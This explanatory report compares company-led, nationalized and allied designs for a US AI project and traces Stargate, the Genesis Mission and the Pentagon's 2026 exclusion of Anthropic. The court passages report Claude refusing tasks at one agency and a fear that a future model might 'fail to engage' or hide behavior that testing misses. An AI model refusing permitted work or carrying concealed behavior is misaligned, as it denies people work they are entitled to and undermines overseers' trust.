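# Private, nationalized and allied designs for a US-led AI project

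## The three designs and where they came from

A US-led AI project is any plan for the United States, alone or with allied democracies, to organize the building of the most capable AI systems so that authoritarian states, especially China, do not build them first. Supporters of such plans disagree over who should do the work. Under the company-led design, private companies build and own the systems while government supplies contracts, permits, protection or oversight. Under the nationalized design, the US government owns or directs one project that builds the most advanced systems. Under the allied design, several democratic states form a consortium to jointly fund and govern one project under an agreement. Most of the founding texts appeared between October 2023 and November 2024.

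### AGI, compute and model weights

All these plans aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as skilled humans. There is no settled test for AGI, and authors set different thresholds for it. With current methods, progress towards it takes growing amounts of compute, the computing capacity, in chips and electricity, that developers use to train and run models. Developers produce a model through a training run, in which thousands of chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months while software repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve the model's outputs. The final numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training run, and needs only enough chips to operate it.

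The cost of a project is in data centers and power plants, which take years to build and can't be carried off, while its value is in the model weights, which a thief with access to the right server can steal. Much of the argument over the three designs stems from this difference, because each design has someone different holding the weights.

### A coalition without an institution

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits for medicine and economic development. He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, a US policy research organization. Amodei writes of "powerful AI" rather than AGI, a term he finds imprecise and too associated with science fiction. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can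 work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies on the resources used to train it. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

Amodei expects AI to improve human health almost by its nature. In the section on politics, he sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy or peace, since AI also improves the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

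Amodei's "current guess" at how to get it starts with a coalition of democracies gaining a clear lead, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and denying its adversaries chips and the equipment that makes them. The coalition would use that lead to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower-era program through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain.

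Amodei's essay names a coalition and a goal but gives no list of members, treaty, budget or voting rule. On organization, he says only that the plan needs close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, along with "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick." He does not say who would make these decisions, which is a serious omission because someone has to grant a country access and withdraw it if the country breaks the terms. If a company holds the weights, its board could refuse a state to which the coalition had promised a share. If the Pentagon holds them, the allies depend on the goodwill of whichever administration is in office.

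The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* with an objection that applies whichever institution runs the project. He argued that the strategy is flawed and against US national security interests even on its own terms, and that if the United States fights China in an AGI race, machines will be the only winners. The dispute is about whether whoever builds AGI first could control it. The three designs mostly assume that someone could, and differ on who that should be.

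### Three ways to fill the gap

The company-led design is the existing arrangement, which is probably why it has no founding manifesto. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and their competitors raise the money, buy the compute, order the training runs, hold the weights and sell access to the models. Government is a customer and, to a limited degree, an overseer; in 2023 several of the companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Amodei's remark about close cooperation fits this design best, though he runs one of the companies. Some of the better arguments for the design come from outside the industry. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, pointed out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that competitors have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and that they have the expertise and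 motive to expose each other's malpractice.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the nationalized design its first prominent statement in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph he published online in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecasts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading companies merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, a coalition of democracies forms, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location. He thinks a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and government, with ties to the Pentagon like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, is more likely than soldiers taking over the laboratories. He leaves civilian uses to private firms once the dangerous period has passed.

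Aschenbrenner's evidence for the forecast is mostly historical analogy. In early March 2020 few officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. After Einstein's 1939 letter, the government set up a committee on uranium, which gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research after months of delay and then ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the same sequence of neglect, alarm and sudden mobilization. Two cases in which Washington eventually acted are weak support for this prediction, because they leave out the alarms that came to nothing. The timetable also depends on AGI arriving when he expects, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the assumptions behind predictions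 of imminent AGI need much more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive. But he also calls the Project "the only sane one" of the options, because he thinks no chief executive should command such a weapon, startups cannot keep out Chinese spies, and commercial pressure would push safety aside. Readers in Washington and San Francisco took the chapter as a proposal as much as a forecast. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project, people in the Silicon Valley AI scene had discussed a Manhattan Project for years, and Aschenbrenner's text brought the idea into the mainstream.

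Official backing followed five months later. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) went to the leaders of both chambers on November 19, 2024. Congress created the Commission in 2000 as an advisory body to study the security implications of trade with China. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission sets a very high bar for AGI, defining it as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and adding that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve members voted for the report, but that single vote covered 32 recommendations on subjects as different as AI and duty-free parcels.

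The steps the Commission listed look quite different from the secret government laboratory that the program's title suggests. The Commission asked for broad multiyear authority, with funding, to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX rating," the highest priority for defense orders, so that suppliers must serve the project before other customers. Neither step transfers ownership or reduces the number of companies at work. Congress could carry out both, and the design would still be company-led, with more public money.

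Proposals for a multinational project are older than either text. In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member states would fund it, and it alone would be allowed to build advanced AI. A piece in Time presented the idea to a general audience as a possible "CERN for AI," after the European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. MAGIC would put safety first and be the world's only such facility, which makes it quite different from Amodei's coalition, whose purpose is to stay ahead of rivals.

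A closer fit came later in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which concentrates on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes an arrangement in which allies get real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States runs the project day to day. The model is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Giving allies a limited say might satisfy them without paralyzing the work. Forethought concedes, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, that such a project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one and might fall behind competitors, and that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. It tentatively ranks the idea first among the feasible options, but it published the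 series as work in progress and does not plan to continue the research.

### Who owns the work, and how many projects there are

Aschenbrenner forecasts that the government will take charge and the companies will combine into one. A country could make either change without the other.

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | A single state laboratory on the lines of the Manhattan Project, or a consortium such as MAGIC that belongs to its member states | Rival state laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Livermore, the two nuclear-weapons design laboratories that the US government owns |
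| **Private** | A merger of the AI companies into one firm that works for the Pentagon as a contractor | The present arrangement, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others in competition |

The venture Aschenbrenner considers most likely falls on the line between the two left-hand cells, because companies and government would be partners in it. Real arrangements often fall between cells. Government control can grow through contracts, rules and orders without any change in who owns the shares. This is called soft nationalization.

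Whether the government should be involved and how many projects there should be are separate questions, and an argument that answers one may leave the other open. Aschenbrenner holds that only the intelligence agencies can protect model weights against a determined Chinese effort, and that this alone makes a government project necessary. Forethought replies that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. So even if Aschenbrenner is right about the agencies, his argument supports public involvement but leaves the number of projects open. The worry that companies will cut corners to beat each other is an argument for fewer projects, or for regulating the existing ones, and has little to do with who owns them. More generally, Forethought denies that a single project is inevitable. It says national security may well draw the government in, but the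 government could get involved through defense contracts and public-private partnerships without merging any companies.

The table cannot distinguish the nationalized design from the allied one, because both can fall in the same cell. They differ in how many governments share the decisions. An American official and a Dutch official may both want a single public project but disagree about nearly everything else in its charter.

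### Control, knowledge and responsibility

Ownership is a poor guide to how a project would behave, so it helps to put the same three tests to every design.

The first is who controls the systems, which includes the power to order a training run, decide who may use the finished model and for what, and shut it down. A company can own its weights outright and still lose much of this control through a contract or a government order, and a state can be a full member of a consortium without having a say in the decisions it cares about.

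The designs also differ in who may know about the systems. Aschenbrenner's researchers would work under constant monitoring in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified information. This would keep out spies, but also outside scientists, reporters, allied governments and most of Congress. Private companies are less secretive, but they decide what to disclose based on their commercial interests, which do not always match the public interest.

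The last test is who is responsible for safety: who has the duty to look for dangerous behavior, who has the authority to stop work when it is found, and who bears the consequences if it is missed. One person or office may hold all three responsibilities, or an engineer may have the duty to look but no authority to stop work. The tests can also conflict. For example, a project that excludes everyone without a clearance loses many of the people who could have noticed that its safety work was poor.

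Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 21, 2026, the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions in funding, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had not started such a project under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defense. Private companies still build the most advanced American models, so the company-led design is the only one of the three in operation. Aschenbrenner expected the Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, so its absence in May 2026 does not refute his forecast.

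## Public support for private infrastructure and science: Stargate and the Genesis Mission

The company-led design already includes some government help. Since January 2025, the White House has publicly backed two large efforts that mix public and private resources. Stargate is a group of data centers that private investors are building for OpenAI. The Genesis Mission is a federal program that gives scientists AI tools, many of them supplied by companies. Either could be mistaken for the start of a national AI project, so it matters how much of each the government owns or directs.

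### Who pays for Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank joined him. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took charge of financing and OpenAI of operations. The other founding investors were Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The US government was not a founding investor.

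Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the Stargate partners get electricity. In July 2025 he signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers and open federal land to them. The order also required the commerce secretary to arrange financial support, which could include loans and guarantees. When OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee the industry's borrowing, the White House AI adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. Altman then said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

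### What the partners have built

Stargate's sites have several owners. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its financial partners own the buildings, Oracle leases them and fills them with chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle. Construction began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his support can't explain why the site exists. Its planned electrical capacity was about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than a large nuclear reactor produces. By September 2025, part of the campus was running OpenAI's work. That month the partners named five more sites, including two in Texas and one in New Mexico, and put Stargate's total planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts.

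The New Mexico site has a similar division of ownership. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, lists the site as under construction, with Oracle owning the chips that OpenAI will use. Epoch AI projects that by the last quarter of 2028 the site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

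Vantage Data Centers is well into building Stargate Frontier, a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. In November 2026 the state gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which sells data on such projects. VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the campus needs. The 2,582 megawatts is the capacity of the power plant, and the computing will need less because operators keep some engines in reserve. The permit came from Texas rather than the federal government, which limits how much a president can promise.

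The largest commitment is in Ohio. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant, supported by at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own and operate the campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). SB Energy plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should start up in 2028. OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032, so the full 10 gigawatts would not be available until the 2030s, if the partners build all of it.

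Nvidia, whose chips will fill the campus, is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of data center capacity. Deutscher cites reports that Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, and will make up a shortfall of as much as $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site. Friar had imagined the government in much the same role. In return for taking on that risk, the government could have asked for a share of the computing capacity in an emergency, for example. It gets no comparable claim because Nvidia is taking on the risk instead, in order to sell chips.

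### What the Genesis order sets up

The government has a much larger role in the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), makes the secretary of energy responsible for carrying out the program. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the work. The program aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), though scientific productivity is notoriously hard to measure.

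The order centers on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that the Energy Department must build and operate. It connects secure cloud services and the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories with federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. In a typical use, a chemist might ask an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, to search decades of records for promising materials. The agent would then simulate the candidates on a supercomputer, send the best ones to a robotic laboratory for testing, and use the results to choose the next batch.

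The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department then had until late August 2026, 270 days after the order, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The work was subject to available appropriations, and the order supplied no money.

The order also does not decide who will own the resulting inventions, leaving the secretary to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Existing law gives a partial answer. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 generally lets universities and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal funding, while the government receives a license to use them. But if a company's model proposes a compound, a university team refines it and a national laboratory proves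 that it works, all three could have a claim, and ownership would depend heavily on the contract they signed beforehand.

### The first year's projects and money

In July 2026 the Energy Department selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Although companies lead few projects, 157 companies take part in at least one, compared with 142 universities. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for using AI to deliver nuclear plants faster and run them at lower cost.

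A second round in October brought the first-year total to 297. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger awards, worth $159 million together. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its demonstration fusion device, and Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, will use AI to design chips that survive extreme cold and radiation. These awards are too recent to have produced much. The annual report that the order requires from the secretary must cover measurable scientific advances, so it will be a better measure than the number of projects.

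The largest budget figure, more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, is also the hardest to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says that more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that the White House expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027. At least some of the $5 billion therefore looks like existing science money under a new heading. Zhang notes that Gil disputes reports that his own office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

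Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing capacity, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for use, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The value of these contributions depends on how they are priced, since tokens at list price may be worth far more on paper than they cost the company to provide. Tokens also can't be used to pay researchers' salaries.

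The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is less than 1 percent of the $54.2 billion the draft would give the department, a total reported in Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Gil told FedScoop that a funding shortage was limiting the program's impact.

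Despite the rejection, lawmakers seem willing to pay for Genesis, but at the scale of an ordinary research program. The House Appropriations Committee presents its energy bill as furthering Trump's order. Picon (2026), in *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*, reports that the bill would spend more on AI and cut or transfer money from renewable energy.

Congress had not settled the final sum by the start of December 2026. The Energy Department was running on 2026 funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on December 11. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by November 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Two days later, negotiators were working on another extension into late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. They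 had not agreed on it, mainly because of a dispute over the war in Iran. An extension would generally hold agencies at existing levels, as Trapnell (2026) explains in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. It would also leave the decision on Genesis to the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

The order says the country needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The effort is linked to that project partly through the Energy Department and its laboratories, which grew out of it. The Pentagon and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal will also use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of components for conventional and nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*.

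Genesis otherwise has little in common with the Manhattan Project, which had a single product. The government paid for the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and owned them, even where a company such as DuPont ran the plant, and it owned the bombs. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, roughly $30 billion in today's money, most of it spent in three years. Genesis works more like a research funding agency with a very good shared computing center. It spreads much smaller sums over hundreds of projects, from geothermal energy to particle physics, and the Energy Department announces the winners on its website.

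Genesis also lacks the goal that advocates of an AI Manhattan Project want. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a program to race to AGI, but the order never mentions AGI. It does provide for training "scientific foundation models," which learn from data in a particular field and help with problems in that field. The University of California San Diego, for example, will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train models on it. The department's October announcement calls such work "Super Intelligence," where its July announcement mostly said "AI," but the projects still do the same work.

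None of this amounts to training a general-purpose frontier model. The order doesn't require one, and the 12 October awards average about $13 million each, far too little for such a training run. The department said in July that researchers will get advanced AI models through industry partners. The platform's supercomputers can support large training runs, and secret work could exist, but there is no public evidence that Genesis competes with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in developing frontier models. To compete, the government would have to buy or build far more computing capacity. The Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, but Congress hasn't approved it.

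### What the government gets in return

Stargate gives OpenAI computing capacity on a scale it could not finance alone, and gives its partners a customer for decades. The companies also have the support of a president who wants construction to move quickly. The government gets data centers on American soil, where its laws apply, and jobs it can take credit for. OpenAI expects the Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 long-term ones. None of this gives the government a say in which models OpenAI trains there, who may use them or who holds the weights.

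Permits give governments control mainly before construction. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on pausing data center permits until the state had new safeguards. Cleanview reports that after the state issued the Stargate Frontier permit, she said she would have no power to stop data centers that already had permits. Officials can attach conditions to an application for gas engines, but these usually concern air quality and noise, and they are a clumsy way to influence how the data center's chips are used.

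Divided ownership would complicate any later government attempt to take control. At Abilene, the buildings, chips and models belong to different firms. In Ohio, a SoftBank subsidiary will own the campus, while Nvidia carries much of the financial risk. A government that took over OpenAI would acquire its leases, contracts and bills, but would still need Oracle, SB Energy and other firms to cooperate to keep the computers running.

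Genesis gives officials more direct authority. They choose the projects, decide who may enter the platform and set the security rules for outside partners. They also control federal scientific datasets that companies want, which the order describes as the largest such collection in the world. Under the order, outside partners that meet federal requirements can gain access to data and computing environments. A company that joins can learn what scientists need and may gain them as long-term customers.

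This authority covers only the platform. The order requires user vetting and strict cybersecurity, but it doesn't require testing the companies' models for dangerous behavior or grant a right to inspect how the companies train them. If a company broke the rules, the Energy Department could cut off its access to federal data and laboratories. The company would keep its model, and the department would need to find another model for the scientists who had relied on it.

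## The Pentagon as customer of private AI companies

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses AI models for intelligence analysis and cyber operations. Losing access to a company's model matters much more there than in science, where researchers can usually wait for another one. In 2026 Anthropic refused to sell its models on the Pentagon's terms. The dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of how much control a company keeps under the company-led design.

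### What the military buys

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Each agreement allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks in February 2026. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group that included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), but not Anthropic.

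*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how the Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic worked, and neither side disputes these facts. Anthropic trains versions of its model Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each version on prompts that resemble real tasks before approving it. Once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests.

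The Pentagon has day-to-day control of a working copy of the model but does not own the model itself. It cannot order a training run or count on the next version suiting its needs. Anthropic limited how the military used Claude through a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do. The military's version was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not directly see whether the Pentagon followed the policy.

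### Two limits and a deadline

These two limits caused no trouble for about two years. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the fall of 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

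Amodei negotiated for Anthropic by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

An overseas operation made the quarrel worse. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with a software vendor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

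Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that his many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

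Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The measures against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced a cloud provider that hosts Claude for hospitals to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its classified deal the same evening.

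Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two procurement laws. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million to Anthropic over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, including 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and nobody can test it because a judge suspended the measures within a month.

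### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims on August 27. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that a company that openly insists on contract terms doesn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, in violation of the Fifth. She cited Michael's friendly email and the threat to use the Defense Production Act as signs that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Her injunction still allows the Pentagon to stop buying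 Claude by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one on September 25 (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

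The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions." He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He also rejected the retaliation claim that had succeeded in California, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would leave contractors to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat."

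The evidence that Claude had served the government poorly was weak. The majority relied partly on refusals at one agency, which Judge Lin identified as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. By the summer the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. It argued instead that the company might slip unwanted behavior into a future version.

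That fear is harder to dismiss, because developers can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and testing may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. During oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas, called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so any concern about opacity applies to OpenAI and Google too. Anthropic differed from them in saying it was unwilling to support two kinds of use.

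The rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. The government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott remain blocked, while the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that the Pentagon's deadline for ending its own dealings with the company is September 30.

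Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, though. The exclusion stays in force while the request is pending.

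### Who should decide what the military may do

Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress can change it for every agency and supplier at once, whereas a company's terms bind only its own customers and can change whenever its managers do. A firm that sells the Air Force a jet doesn't choose where the jet flies. The Pentagon also worried about delays. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a company to decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues in *AFPI Responds to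 Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's case begins with a company's ordinary freedom not to sell. Drug makers have refused to supply their products for executions, which are lawful, and few people think this gives them control over prisons. Anthropic also knows things about Claude that its customers don't, including how it fails, so some of the limits Anthropic sets are closer to safety warnings than to political opinions. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first what the law permits, often in secret, and Congress wrote much of the law on surveillance before software could read and connect everything an agency collects.

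In October, seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties also warned that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon can take its business elsewhere, and Thayer accepts that Anthropic can refuse to sell to the Pentagon. They disagree about suppliers that want to attach conditions to a sale, and about whether the government may do more than stop buying. The Pentagon has a good case for insisting on terms it can rely on in combat. Its case for the wider penalties is much weaker, because banning Claude from the Treasury, or stopping a defense contractor from using it for unrelated work, does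 not make weapons more reliable.

### How far a company's refusal goes

Anthropic could refuse most effectively before it delivered a model, when it could bargain over terms, train the model differently or walk away. After delivery, it depended on the Pentagon to honor the contract. Once it had refused, the government could take measures that would cost it far more than the lost sale. The courts have blocked the broadest of these measures, but the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law lets the Pentagon exclude an American company for limits it openly builds into its product. Other suppliers will have to take that into account when they negotiate.

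Hegseth could set a short deadline because he had alternatives. OpenAI said its agreement allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. These terms sound close to Anthropic's position, but a limit that depends on law or policy can loosen when either changes, and Anthropic wanted limits that would hold regardless. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." His judgment deserves some caution because he was criticizing a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss.

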